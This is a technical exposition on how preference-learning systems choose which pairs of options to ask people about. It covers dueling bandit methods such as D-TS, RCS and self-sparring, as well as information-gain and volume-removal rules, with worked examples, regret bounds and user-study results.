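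When A is champion, the second draw gives both B and C a chance below 1/2 of beating A about 81% of the time, and D-TS then picks A as the opponent too. So D-TS shows A against A with probability 0.86 × 0.81, or about 69%. The regret figures below use the true values assumed earlier, $p_{AB}$ = 0.6 and $p_{AC}$ = 0.9.

| Pair | Chance that D-TS shows it next | Regret if shown |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | 69% | 0 |
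| A and B | 24% | 0.05 |
| B and C | 5% | 0.25 |
| B and B | 1% | 0.10 |

With Thompson sampling, the average regret of the next question is about 0.026, compared with 0.15 for RUCB, which is equally likely to pair A with B or B with C. *POLAR* (2022), a toolkit for tuning robots to people's preferences, uses Thompson sampling instead of RUCB because Thompson sampling is slightly more likely to choose options that already look good.

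With the same figures, seven questions in ten would compare an option with itself, which gives no information about preferences. That does no harm in a search engine, but a person answering thirty questions would waste about twenty of them if the odds stayed like this. A system built to elicit preferences can fix this by leaving the champion out of step 5. D-TS would then compare A with B, the pair most likely to change its recommendation, more than nine times in ten.

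Like RUCB, D-TS keeps a separate record for each pair. *Duel-Evolve* (2026), which compares outputs of language models, describes a version that uses the Bradley–Terry model instead. This version draws a reward for every option and picks the option with the highest, then repeats the draw to pick the opponent. It needs no voting, because each draw always has a highest reward. In the running example, with a flat prior on the rewards, A's chance of being best rises to roughly 0.9, because C's heavy losses to A now also count slightly against B, which only tied with C. This version would compare A with itself about 80% of the time.

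### Why D-TS keeps the confidence bounds

Steps 1 and 5 use confidence bounds, even though the method is based on random draws. Wu and Liu justify the bounds with the extreme case mentioned earlier. In that case, option 1 beats every rival with probability 0.501, while option 2 loses narrowly to option 1 but always beats the others.

Suppose there are ten options, and option 2 beats options 3 to 10 in almost every draw. Option 1's matches are all close to even, so early on it beats only four or five of its nine rivals in a typical draw. Option 2 is therefore champion nearly every time. Its opponent is either option 1 or option 2 itself, because the new draw gives each of the others a chance far below 1/2 of beating option 2. The system hardly ever compares option 1 with options 3 to 10, so it doesn't learn that option 1 beats them. Even a clear result between options 1 and 2 would not help,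 because option 2 would still beat the other eight in almost every draw.

The upper bounds break this cycle. The system keeps comparing option 2 with option 1, and eventually option 2's upper bound against option 1 falls below 1/2. From then on option 2 could beat at most eight rivals, while option 1 could still beat all nine, so step 1 removes option 2. With α = 0.51 this takes about eight million comparisons between the two. If regret depends on the preference probabilities, the system loses little in the meantime, because option 2 is almost as good as option 1 by that measure.

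The lower bounds in step 5 matter when no option beats all the others. A Copeland winner may then lose to some rival, and that rival's draws against it will nearly always be above 1/2. Without the lower bounds, the system would keep showing that rival and never settle on comparing the winner with itself. Wu and Liu found this when they tested D-TS without either set of bounds on an artificial problem with a cycle, where regret grew in proportion to the number of comparisons. The bounds mainly help when preferences are unusual. On two realistic ranking problems, the version without them could do better, and Wu and Liu observe that the upper bounds seldom remove anything in practice.

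### What the proof guarantees

Wu and Liu measure regret by Copeland score, the share of rivals that an option beats, however narrowly. In the running example the scores are 1 for A, 1/2 for B and 0 for C, so showing A with B adds 1/4 to the regret and showing B with C adds 3/4. The choice of measure matters little to the proof, because the proof bounds how often each bad pair can appear.

Once the system has chosen champion *i*, choosing an opponent is like an ordinary bandit problem in which option *j* pays out with probability $p_{ji}$ and *i* itself pays exactly 1/2. The proof covers three cases, assuming that no pair is exactly even:

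- If *j* is worse than the champion, the pair appears at most about $\ln T / d(p_{ji}, 1/2)$ times, where *d* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
- If *j* is better than the champion, the lower bound in step 5 limits the pair to about $4\alpha \ln T / \Delta_{ji}^2$ appearances, where $\Delta_{ji}$ is the distance between $p_{ji}$ and 1/2.
- An option that is not a winner meets itself only a limited number of times, however large *T* becomes. The draws that lead to B against B would otherwise lead to B against A, and each comparison of B with A makes it less likely that the next draw favours B.

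For A and B, the limit is 50 ln *T* when A is champion and 204 ln *T* when B is. The smaller limit matches the minimum that Komiyama and colleagues derived for any rule. The larger one comes from the confidence bounds, and Wu and Liu think that relying on these bounds makes their result too pessimistic.

Adding up all pairs gives regret of order K² log *T* for K options. With a Condorcet winner, a further argument lowers it to order

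$$K \log T + K^2 \log\log T$$

An inferior option becomes champion only about K log *T* times. Within those rounds, choosing its opponent is a separate bandit problem, and the number of times a weak opponent appears grows only roughly as the logarithm of the number of those rounds, which produces the double logarithm. This works because a Thompson draw depends only on the results so far, not on the round number *t*. The argument would not apply to RUCB, whose bonus grows with *t* even for pairs that the system has stopped showing.

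The improvement is smaller than it looks because the K² term can still be much larger than the K term. After a million comparisons among 64 options, log *T* is about 14 and log log *T* about 2.6, so the K² term is about twelve times as large, ignoring constants. The full bound also contains a term of order K³ that does not depend on *T*. The 2014 version of RUCB has a better guarantee, of order K log *T*. But D-TS had lower regret than RUCB on every problem with a Condorcet winner that Wu and Liu tried, so here too the proven bounds are a poor way to predict which rule does better.

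### The Microsoft ranking experiment

The main experiment used a table of preference probabilities for 136 rankers, which Zoghi and colleagues had derived from Microsoft's Learning to Rank data. Wu and Liu took two sets of five rankers from this table, one with a Condorcet winner and one without. They used the probabilities to simulate answers and ran each selection rule 500 times, shuffling the rankers before each run so that no rule could benefit from their order.

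In the set with a Condorcet winner, the best ranker beats the others with probabilities from 0.535 to 0.765. D-TS had much lower regret than RUCB. It also had lower regret than RMED1, even though no rule can do better than RMED1 in the long run. Regret grew at similar rates under D-TS and RMED1, but D-TS reached its long-run rate sooner. Wu and Liu suggest that a few unlucky early answers can make RMED1 concentrate on the wrong options for a while. Thompson sampling recovers faster because it always leaves the best option some chance of appearing. That advantage should matter most when answers are few, though the experiments used far more comparisons than one person could make.

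The other set is much harder. Every preference probability lies between 0.46 and 0.54, and three of the five rankers are Copeland winners, each beating three others. D-TS breaks ties at random, so it keeps switching between the three winners and must learn how each compares with its rivals. A variant called D-TS+ breaks ties by estimated future regret instead. For each tied option *i*, it computes

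$$\tilde{R}_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{\tilde{r}_{ij}}{d(\theta_{ij}, 1/2)}$$

and picks the option with the lowest total. Here $\tilde{r}_{ij}$ is the regret of showing *i* with *j* if the drawn preferences were true, and dividing by the divergence multiplies it by roughly the number of comparisons needed to settle the pair. The regret of D-TS+ was less than 10% of that of CCB, the Copeland version of RUCB.

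D-TS+ also beat ECW-RMED, a Copeland version of RMED, while plain D-TS did worse than ECW-RMED. The regret of D-TS+ also varied much less from run to run. After a million comparisons, its standard deviation was 13% of the mean, against almost 200% for ECW-RMED. For anyone who will run the system only once, this variation matters as much as the average.

The better tie-breaking in D-TS+ does not always help. On an artificial problem with several equally good winners, ECW-RMED had lower regret than both D-TS and D-TS+, and D-TS+ improved little on D-TS. In the running example, D-TS+ would choose the same way as D-TS. A tie there means that A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, so all three have the same score, every estimated regret is zero, and the choice is still random. Wu and Liu add that D-TS might suit a restaurant recommender better, because users may not want the same winner every time.

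### Thompson sampling for the champion only

Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2014) combined Thompson sampling with RUCB before D-TS did, in *Relative Confidence Sampling for Efficient On-Line Ranker Evaluation*. Their method is the hybrid mentioned earlier, *relative confidence sampling* (RCS). According to Wu and Liu, RCS chooses as champion the option that beats every other option in a posterior draw, or picks one at random if none does.

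In the running example, A beats both rivals in 81% of draws and B does so in about 10%. The rest have no overall winner, so the champion is picked at random. Overall, A is champion about 84% of the time, B about 13% and C about 3%. RUCB's second stage then pairs A with B, B with C, and C with B, so RCS shows A with B 84% of the time and B with C 16% of the time. Every answer provides some information because RCS never shows an option with itself at this stage. Its average regret is about 0.08, between those of D-TS and RUCB.

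In Wu and Liu's tests on real ranking and preference data, RCS had lower regret than RUCB but much higher regret than D-TS. They attribute the higher regret to the rule that the champion must beat every rival, because a single unlucky value can then exclude the true winner. With 64 options, the winner needs 63 favourable values in the same draw. RCS has no proven regret bound.

### One record for each option

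*Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2017) simplifies the problem further with *self-sparring*, which keeps a single tally of each option's wins and losses against all opponents instead of a separate record for each pair. The system draws a value for every option from the resulting Beta distributions and picks the option with the highest, then draws again to pick the opponent. It can draw more times to show several options at once, which suits settings such as clinical treatment, where a patient may be able to compare more than two. The person can rank all the options shown or just name the best.

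In the running example, A has 30 wins and 10 losses, B has 9 and 13, and C has 3 and 19. A draws the highest value more than 99% of the time, so self-sparring would show A against itself in about 99% of questions, far more often than D-TS. But the chance that A really beats B is still only 81%. The extra confidence comes from A's 18 wins over C, which self-sparring counts in the same way as wins over B. (If self-sparring had chosen the first 42 questions, it would probably have shown C much less often.)

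The method eventually corrects itself. Each time A is compared with itself, its record gains one win and one loss, so its average moves towards 1/2. After 100 such comparisons, the value sampled for B would be higher than A's about 12% of the time. The system would then start testing B again, but only after asking up to a hundred questions from which it learns nothing about the person.

In the long run, the system's favourite option becomes the usual opponent, so each option's average approaches its chance of beating the best one. Sui and colleagues prove that self-sparring converges to the best option, with regret of order K ln *T*/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the best two options. The proof assumes that the options have a consistent order. It also assumes that for any three options ranked *i* above *j* above *k*,

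$$p_{ik} - p_{jk} \;\geq\; \gamma\,\big(p_{ij} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

for some fixed positive number γ. In other words, if *i* is better than *j*, it must also do better than *j* against weaker opponents, by at least some fraction of its lead over *j*. The Bradley–Terry model meets this condition as long as the rewards stay within a fixed range. The table of X, Y and Z in the opening section breaks it. X beats Y, but against Z, X wins 51% of the time and Y wins 95%.

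### Learning from two attempts at a task

Sometimes the system cannot choose exactly what the person will see. A robot learning a task can choose a *policy*, a rule for how to act in each state, but chance also affects what happens when it follows the policy. The person compares two recorded attempts, called *trajectories*. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) adapts self-sparring's idea of drawing both competitors from the same posterior to this setting.

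*Dueling posterior sampling* keeps one posterior over how the environment responds to actions and another over the reward for each action in each state. In each round, the system:

1. draws one version of the environment and one set of rewards, and computes the best policy for them;
2. repeats the draw to get another policy;
3. follows each policy for a fixed number of steps and asks the person which attempt was better;
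4. updates both posteriors.

The hard part is deciding which actions deserve credit for the preferred attempt. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 40 unknown rewards, and each answer supplies at most one bit. Novoseller and colleagues assume that an attempt's value is the sum of the rewards along the way. They describe each attempt by a list $x$ of how many times it took each action in each state, and subtract one list from the other. If $\bar{r}$ is the list of true rewards, the chance that the person prefers attempt 2 is

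$$P(2 \text{ preferred to } 1) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \bar{r}^{\top}(x_2 - x_1)$$

Bayesian linear regression can then estimate the rewards from the answers. Anything the two attempts share cancels out, so the answer provides no information about it, even though both attempts count towards the regret.

The self-comparison problem is milder here. Even if the two draws lead to the same policy, that policy can produce two different attempts by chance, and the person's choice between them still provides evidence about the rewards. Both attempts also show how the environment behaves.

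Novoseller and colleagues prove that regret per step, averaged over the prior, approaches zero over time. As far as they knew, this was the first such guarantee for reinforcement learning from preferences. The proof relies on the straight-line formula above, which gives valid probabilities only if the differences in value are small, whereas the Bradley–Terry curve levels off near 0 and 1. They also assume that trying out a policy takes at least as much time or effort as asking the person about it. This is reasonable for a physical robot, but not for a simulator that can produce thousands of attempts between questions.

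### Drawing a whole reward function

For options described by features, D-TS has the same problem as RUCB, since it cannot keep a record for every pair. Lazzaro, Buffelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Finite Time Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization*, extend Thompson sampling to this case. Their method takes the same kind of estimated reward difference as MaxMinLCB, $h_t(x, x')$, and a covariance $k_t$ that describes the uncertainty about these differences. It treats them as the mean and covariance of a Gaussian process and draws two independent random functions, $\tilde{h}^{(1)}$ and $\tilde{h}^{(2)}$. It then picks any reference option $x_0$ and shows

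$$x_t = \arg\max_x \tilde{h}^{(1)}(x, x_0), \qquad x'_t = \arg\max_x \tilde{h}^{(2)}(x, x_0)$$

The choice of reference does not affect which option scores highest. Lazzaro and colleagues prove that every function drawn this way has the form $\tilde{f}(x) - \tilde{f}(x')$, so changing the reference adds the same constant to every option's score. Upper confidence bounds lack this property, because the uncertainty about a difference depends on both options. This gives Thompson sampling a practical advantage, because the system can search for each option separately, while MaxMinLCB has to search over pairs.

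The method needs wider draws than the posterior alone would give. The analysis multiplies the standard deviation of each draw by

$$\beta_t(\delta) = 4B + 2\sqrt{\frac{2\kappa}{\lambda}\Big(\Gamma(t) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)}$$

*B* limits how complicated the reward function can be, and λ sets how strongly the estimate favours simple functions. Γ(*t*) is the most that *t* comparisons could reveal about the reward function under the chosen kernel. With probability greater than 1 − 2δ, the cumulative regret after *T* comparisons is then at most of order

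$$\beta_T(\delta)\sqrt{T\,\Gamma(T)}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Thompson sampling has a guarantee of the same order when it receives numerical scores, so having only comparisons does not change how fast the bound grows with *T*.

It can still change the constant a great deal. The factor κ is large when some comparisons have nearly certain outcomes, because their answers give little information about the size of the difference in reward. If rewards differ by at most 2, κ is about 9.5, and if they can differ by 6, it is about 400. For the Matérn-5/2 kernel, which the experiments use, the bound grows more slowly than *T* only with fewer than five features. With five or more, the bound does not guarantee that the average regret falls.

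MaxMinLCB has a guarantee of the same order, and neither method was clearly better in the experiments. On the one-dimensional Ackley function, with 300 comparisons and 30 runs, the two had similar cumulative regret, though Thompson sampling was showing better options by the end. Lazzaro and colleagues also tried a more practical problem, finding the mixture of silver, gold and zinc that produces the most hydrogen as a catalyst. They simulated the comparisons from the recorded yields of 63 mixtures. After 800 comparisons, Thompson sampling was showing better mixtures than the three other comparison-based methods, and its cumulative regret was again close to MaxMinLCB's.

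Thompson sampling with direct measurements of the yield did much better than any of them for the same number of queries. The researchers then gave both versions the same budget and made each measurement cost one, three, five or seven times as much as a comparison. Comparisons gave better results once measurements were expensive enough.

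## How does information gain choose a pair?

A rule based on information gain picks the pair whose comparison should reveal the most about the person's preferences. It ignores how good the options are, whereas RUCB and Thompson sampling favour options that might be the best. The rule suits a system that needs an accurate estimate of every reward, such as one that trains a reward model. In 1956, the statistician D. V. Lindley proposed measuring experiments by the information they are expected to provide.

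### From uncertain rewards to uncertain answers

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. If a question has two possible answers and one of them has probability *p*, the entropy of the answer is

$$h(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. The person's rewards also have an entropy, which is high when the posterior spreads over many possible values and falls as the posterior narrows.

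Write *r* for the rewards and *y* for the next answer. The *mutual information* between them, or information gain, is the expected fall in the entropy of the rewards:

$$I(r; y) = H(r) - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H(r \mid y)\big]$$

Calculating the gain directly from this formula takes a lot of computation. The system would need a new posterior for each possible answer to each possible question, which for fifty paintings means 2,450 posteriors before every query. The entropy of a distribution over many rewards is also hard to estimate.

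Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoid both problems by turning the formula round. Bayes' rule implies that

$$\frac{p(r \mid y)}{p(r)} = \frac{p(y \mid r)}{p(y)}$$

The average logarithm of the left side is the amount that the answer reveals about the rewards. The average logarithm of the right side is the amount that the rewards would reveal about the answer. The two amounts must be equal, so

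$$I(r; y) = H(y) - \mathbb{E}_r\big[H(y \mid r)\big]$$

This version needs only the posterior that the system already has and the entropies of a two-way answer. *H*(*y*) is the system's uncertainty about what the person will say. The other term is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, even if the system knew the rewards exactly, because people do not always answer consistently. The information gain is *H*(*y*) minus this remaining uncertainty, and it lies between 0 and 1 bit because there are only two possible answers.

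Houlsby and colleagues named the rule *Bayesian active learning by disagreement*, or BALD, because the gain is highest when plausible hypotheses each predict the answer confidently but disagree. The rule maximizes the gain from the next question only, because planning a whole sequence is computationally hard.

### Two pairs that both look even

Suppose the system has two equally likely hypotheses about a person and is considering two pairs. Under both hypotheses, the person is indifferent between the options in the first pair. In the second pair, the person has a 0.9 chance of choosing the left option under one hypothesis and a 0.1 chance under the other.

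| Pair | Chance that the left option wins, under each hypothesis | Average | Uncertainty about the answer | Noise in the answer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Disputed | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

The system cannot predict the person's answer for either pair. An answer about the disputed pair raises the probability of one hypothesis from 50% to 90%, while an answer about the indifferent pair is a coin toss and leaves both hypotheses as likely as before. The disputed pair is also easier for the person to judge, because they have a clear preference whichever hypothesis is true.

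Maximum entropy sampling, a rule that drops the noise term, would treat the two pairs as equally good. It works when all measurements have the same noise, because subtracting a constant does not change which question ranks first. When people choose between options, the noise varies from pair to pair. Houlsby and colleagues point out that the rule then keeps selecting questions whose answers are close to random.

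The noise term comes from an assumed model of how people answer, so a wrong model also gives the wrong gain.

### The rule in the running example

When the system keeps a separate Beta(*a*, *b*) posterior for each pair, the gain has an exact formula. With $\bar p = a/(a+b)$,

$$I = h(\bar p) - \frac{\psi(a+b+1) - \bar p\,\psi(a+1) - (1-\bar p)\,\psi(b+1)}{\ln 2}$$

Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. At whole numbers, its values differ by sums of simple fractions. For B and C, whose posterior is Beta(2, 2), the numerator is 1/3 + 1/4 = 0.583, so the noise is 0.842 bits.

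| Pair | Record | Uncertainty about the answer | Noise in the answer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 12–8 | 0.976 | 0.944 | 0.032 |
| A and C | 18–2 | 0.575 | 0.544 | 0.031 |
| B and C | 1–1 | 1.000 | 0.842 | 0.158 |

The rule shows B with C, the two options least likely to be the best. It would never show A with A, because the information gain from that pair is zero.

A with B and A with C have almost the same gain, even though one result is hard to predict and the other is nearly certain. This is because the gain for a pair with *n* answers is roughly 0.72/(*n* + 3) bits, whichever option is winning. When each pair has its own record, maximising information gain therefore means asking about the pair with the fewest answers. The system would keep showing B with C until that pair also had about 20 answers, and would then share its questions almost evenly among the three pairs.

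### What a shared reward model changes

The rule becomes more selective when the pairs share a set of rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, with a flat prior on the rewards, all 42 answers count as evidence about B and C. Together they imply that B would beat C about 79% of the time, and the gain from asking falls from 0.158 to about 0.06 bits. The gains for the other two pairs stay close to 0.03. B with C is still the most informative pair, but its lead has shrunk from five times to about twice. (A system that wanted to know only which option is best would measure a different gain.)

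Mikhailiuk, Wilmot and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing*, tested how much this sharing matters when people compare the quality of images or videos. To save time, most earlier methods updated only the scores of the two items in a pair when estimating how informative its answer would be. The researchers' method, ASAP, recalculates the posterior from all the answers so far. It uses a fast approximation to limit computation, and it usually skips pairs whose outcome is obvious, which avoids up to 80% of the calculations.

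In a simulation with 200 items, ASAP needed 7,065 comparisons to reach a set accuracy, while Hybrid-MST, one of the best older methods, needed 10,550. At five seconds per comparison, that is 9.8 hours instead of 14.6. With 20 items, the time fell from 120 minutes to 40. Unless all the items were close in quality, ASAP mostly compared items with similar scores. When one item is much better than another, every plausible set of scores predicts the same winner, so the answer reveals little about which set is right.

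In these simulations, always asking the single most informative question reduced accuracy because it led the system to compare some items far more often than others. Choosing a batch of informative pairs that linked all the items, so that each item appeared at least once per batch, gave better results.

### Volume removal and the identical pair

Before robotics researchers adopted information gain, many used a rule called *volume removal*. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, calls it the dominant approach to choosing such questions. Under this rule, every hypothesis about the person carries a weight, and an answer multiplies that weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the answer. Hypotheses that predicted the answer badly lose most of their weight. The system picks the question with the highest expected loss of weight over all hypotheses. For two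 options, that loss is

$$1 - P_1^2 - P_2^2$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the average predicted chances that the person picks each one. The loss is highest, at 1/2, when both chances are 0.5.

The formula depends only on the average prediction, so it has the same fault as maximum entropy sampling. The indifferent and disputed pairs above both score 1/2, the highest possible value, and so do two copies of the same option. When the system asks about two copies, either answer halves the weight of every hypothesis, so rescaling the weights to add up to 1 returns them to what they were before. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Asking Easy Questions* that a set of identical options always achieves the maximum, however many options the question has.

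Yet volume removal had worked in practice. In simulations in Bıyık's thesis, robots learned successfully from its questions, and learned faster after seeing one demonstration of the task. With a demonstration, the system learned as much about a driving task from ten comparisons as it did from 30 without one. Bıyık and colleagues attribute the method's success to the search for questions usually stopping at a local peak, where the options differed, instead of finding the highest-scoring question.

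Questions of that kind can still be very hard to answer. Suppose a household robot is learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, and every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally plausible. Volume removal selects the pair 4.9 and 5.1, because a perfectly consistent person's answer would eliminate half the range. But a real person cannot see the difference between those speeds.

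In the running example, with the Bradley–Terry model, volume removal would show A with B, because the predicted result of 63% to 37% is the closest to even. If the only goal is to find the best option, A with B is a better question than B with C. But the rule selects A with B because the result is hard to predict, and it would rank two copies of C higher if they were available.

### Estimating the gain from samples

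Bıyık and colleagues applied information gain to robots that learn from comparisons of trajectories. They describe each trajectory ξ by a short list of features Φ(ξ), such as speed and distance from obstacles, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum, $R(\xi) = \omega^{\top}\Phi(\xi)$. The system has to learn the weights ω. Their posterior has no simple formula, so the system draws *M* samples from it and estimates the gain of a query *Q* as

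$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{q \in Q}\sum_{\omega} P(q \mid Q, \omega)\,\log_2 \frac{M\,P(q \mid Q, \omega)}{\sum_{\omega'} P(q \mid Q, \omega')}$$

For each possible answer *q*, the fraction compares the answer's probability under one sample with its average probability over all the samples. If every sample makes the same prediction, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the gain is 0. With two samples that predict 0.9 and 0.1, the formula gives the 0.53 bits found above. The calculation reuses the same samples for every candidate question, so it takes about as long as volume removal.

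The same calculation appears outside robotics. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) uses samples this way to learn how a decision-maker weighs competing goals. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) tests BALD as a way to choose questions about people's moral preferences.

### Simulated users

Bıyık and colleagues first compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, a car driving near another car, a robot that tosses an object into a basket, and a Fetch robot arm that reaches for a target among obstacles. For each task, they generated 500,000 random pairs of trajectories and used each rule to choose questions from that set. They simulated 100 users with random reward weights, who answered according to the Bradley–Terry model. They measured success by *alignment*,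 the average cosine of the angle between the true weights and samples from the posterior. Alignment is 1 when every sample points in the same direction as the true weights.

Information gain learned faster than volume removal on all four tasks. It also did better on the three tasks where the researchers let both rules search over all possible trajectories instead of a fixed set. Its questions produced far fewer wrong answers than those from volume removal, especially early on, but only slightly fewer than random questions. So most of the gap in wrong answers arose because volume removal's questions were unusually hard.

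The researchers also tried letting users answer "about equal". In their model, a person notices a difference only if it is large enough, and a parameter δ sets the threshold. The chance of choosing trajectory 1 outright is

$$P(1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\delta + R(\xi_2) - R(\xi_1)}}$$

and the chance of answering "about equal" is $(e^{2\delta} - 1)\,P(1)\,P(2)$. They set δ to 1. If the two rewards are the same, the person then says "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each trajectory 27% of the time. If the rewards differ by 2, the person says "about equal" 22% of the time, picks the better trajectory 73% of the time and makes a mistake only 5% of the time. Under the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the mistake rate for that pair would be 12%.

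This third answer helped both rules. It fixes the worst fault of volume removal, which was giving the top score to a question about identical trajectories, because the three answers to that question are not equally likely. Information gain still learned faster than volume removal. To test whether the third answer helped only by reducing mistakes, the researchers ran a version that discarded the "about equal" answers. Learning slowed on three of the four tasks, so those answers were informative in themselves. The third answer also helped when the system had to estimate δ for each user.

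### When to stop asking

Information gain also provides a way to decide when to stop. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a cost *c*(*Q*), measured in bits, and choose the question with the highest gain after subtracting it. The system stops when even the best question costs more than it would reveal:

$$\max_Q \big[I(\omega; q \mid Q) - c(Q)\big] < 0$$

In the running example with separate records, suppose the system asks another question only if it expects the answer to provide more than 0.05 bits of information. It would ask about B and C until that pair had about a dozen answers and then stop. It would still have roughly a one in five chance of being wrong about whether A is better than B, because the stopping rule depends on the expected information about all the preferences, not on the risk of recommending the wrong option.

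The paper proves that this stopping point is optimal by arguing that information from several questions overlaps, so later questions cannot make up for a loss on the next one. That argument holds for a list of questions fixed in advance. A system that adapts to earlier answers can sometimes do better, because one answer can make another question much more informative than it was at the start. Stopping as soon as the next question would bring a net loss may then be too early.

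In the tests, pairs of trajectories that differed mainly in one feature had a lower cost, since people may find them easier to interpret. The researchers used 100 simulated users to set the general level of the cost, so that the system would stop about when alignment levelled off. With 100 new users, the rule stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. A flat cost per question gave similar results.

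### Real users

The study with people had 15 participants for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical Fetch robot. Each participant answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by volume removal and half by information gain, without knowing which rule had chosen each question. After each question, participants rated how easy the choice had been from 1 to 7 and said whether they could tell the two trajectories apart.

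Participants found the questions chosen by information gain easier in all three settings (*p* < 0.005). With volume removal, they often saw no difference between the options. The difference in how often this happened under the two rules was statistically significant in both simulations but not on the physical robot.

The researchers also tested whether the easier questions taught the system less. At the end of the driving and tossing sessions, participants watched two trajectories, each optimised for the reward the system had learned using one of the rules. They preferred the trajectory from information gain in both tasks (*p* < 0.05). The researchers skipped this test for the physical robot because optimising its trajectories would have taken too long.

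The study is good evidence against volume removal, but it doesn't show how much information gain improves on simpler methods, because no participant answered a set of randomly chosen questions. The researchers also asked participants to rank the features before starting, to encourage consistent answers. People who have just worked out their priorities may fit the model better than ordinary users would.

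### Rewards that are not weighted sums

A weighted sum cannot represent a preference for a moderate speed, because its reward either rises or falls over the whole range of speeds. A Gaussian process can, but drawing samples is slow because the system has to sample the rewards of each candidate pair, whereas one draw of the weights in a weighted sum gives the reward of every trajectory.

Houlsby and colleagues derived a formula that needs no sampling. Approximate the posterior for the difference in reward between two options by a normal distribution with mean μ and variance *g*, in units where the noise in the person's answer has variance 1. Then

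$$I \approx h\!\left(\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{g+1}}\right)\right) - \frac{C}{\sqrt{g + C^2}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2(g + C^2)}\right), \qquad C = \sqrt{\frac{\pi \ln 2}{2}} \approx 1.04$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. The formula replaces the entropy curve in the noise term with a bell curve of nearly the same shape, which introduces an error of at most 0.27%.

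If μ is 0, the system gives both options an equal chance of winning, and the gain depends only on *g*. The gain is 0 when *g* = 0, about 0.28 bits when *g* = 1 and about 0.54 bits when *g* = 4. Two identical options always have *g* = 0, because the difference between their rewards is certain to be zero. The rule therefore favours pairs whose predicted rewards are close but whose true rewards may be far apart.

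Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, used this kind of approximation to teach a robot a variant of mini-golf. Ten people each gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot could vary the speed and angle of its shot, but it was not given the scores or the targets' locations. Each person compared 50 pairs of shots: 15 chosen by information gain with a Gaussian process, 15 by information gain with a weighted sum, 15 at random for a second Gaussian process, and five at random for testing.

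| Choice of questions | Reward model | Test answers predicted correctly | Rating of the final shot (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | Gaussian process | 74% | 6.9 |
| Random | Gaussian process | 62% | 5.1 |
| Information gain | Weighted sum | 62% | 3.4 |

Information gain helped when the reward model was flexible enough (*p* < 0.05 on both measures), although the test had only 50 answers in total. When the reward model was a weighted sum, questions chosen by information gain led to worse shots than random questions with a Gaussian process. The best shot under a weighted sum is always at an extreme of speed or angle, so the robot could not learn to aim at targets in the middle.

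The researchers also found in simulations that the choice of test trajectories can hide the benefit of information gain. In most random trajectories, little happens. For example, a car rolls slightly back and forth, or a tosser misses the object. When the test consists mainly of such trajectories, random questions can seem as good as questions chosen by information gain, or even better. The researchers therefore tested on a deliberately varied set of trajectories.

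### Does less uncertainty mean less error?

The usual goal is a small error in the estimated preferences, which is not the same as low entropy. In *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019) worked out how the two are related. They represent items, such as dishes, as points in a space with *d* dimensions, where similar items are close together. The person's taste is also a point in this space, and the person tends to prefer whichever item is nearer to it. Each comparison of two items therefore gives a noisy indication of which side of the boundary halfway between them the person's point is on.

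For posteriors of the kind that arise in this model, Canal and colleagues prove that low entropy goes together with low *volume*, which they define as the determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix. The average squared error of the best estimate is the trace of the same matrix, and

$$\text{error} = \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma) \;\geq\; d\,|\Sigma|^{1/d}$$

A small error therefore requires a small volume, but the error can be large even when the volume is small. In two dimensions, a posterior with variance 0.01 in both directions has an error of 0.02. A posterior with variance 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in the other has the same volume, but its error is 1.0001, about fifty times as large. In principle, a system could keep gaining information about one aspect of a person's taste while learning almost nothing about another.

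They also prove a limit on how fast any selection rule can learn. If the person's point is equally likely to be anywhere in a cube with sides of length 1, the average squared error after *i* answers is at least

$$\frac{d\,2^{-2i/d}}{2\pi e}$$

The limit exists because an answer to a two-way question provides at most one bit of information. Halving this minimum takes *d*/2 more answers, which is two in four dimensions and ten in twenty dimensions. So a short questionnaire can work only if a few numbers are enough to describe the person's taste.

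The limit applies to every rule and does not show that information gain comes close to it. Canal and colleagues note that a precise guarantee for information gain is difficult to prove, so they analyse a substitute called *equiprobable, max-variance* (EPMV). EPMV looks for a question whose two answers are equally likely and whose boundary cuts across the direction in which the posterior is widest. If the person could be far from the boundary on either side, their answer is hard to predict but probably clear, as with the disputed pair. When answers contain no noise and the system can create any item, EPMV shrinks the volume to a given size using within a constant factor of the fewest possible questions. The guarantee is weaker when answers are noisy.

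Another substitute, *mean-cut, max-variance* (MCMV), needs much less computation. It places the boundary through the centre of the posterior, so the system does not have to reprocess all the samples for every pair. With four dimensions, 1,000 samples and 10,000 candidate pairs, information gain takes on the order of 40 million operations per question and MCMV about 180,000.

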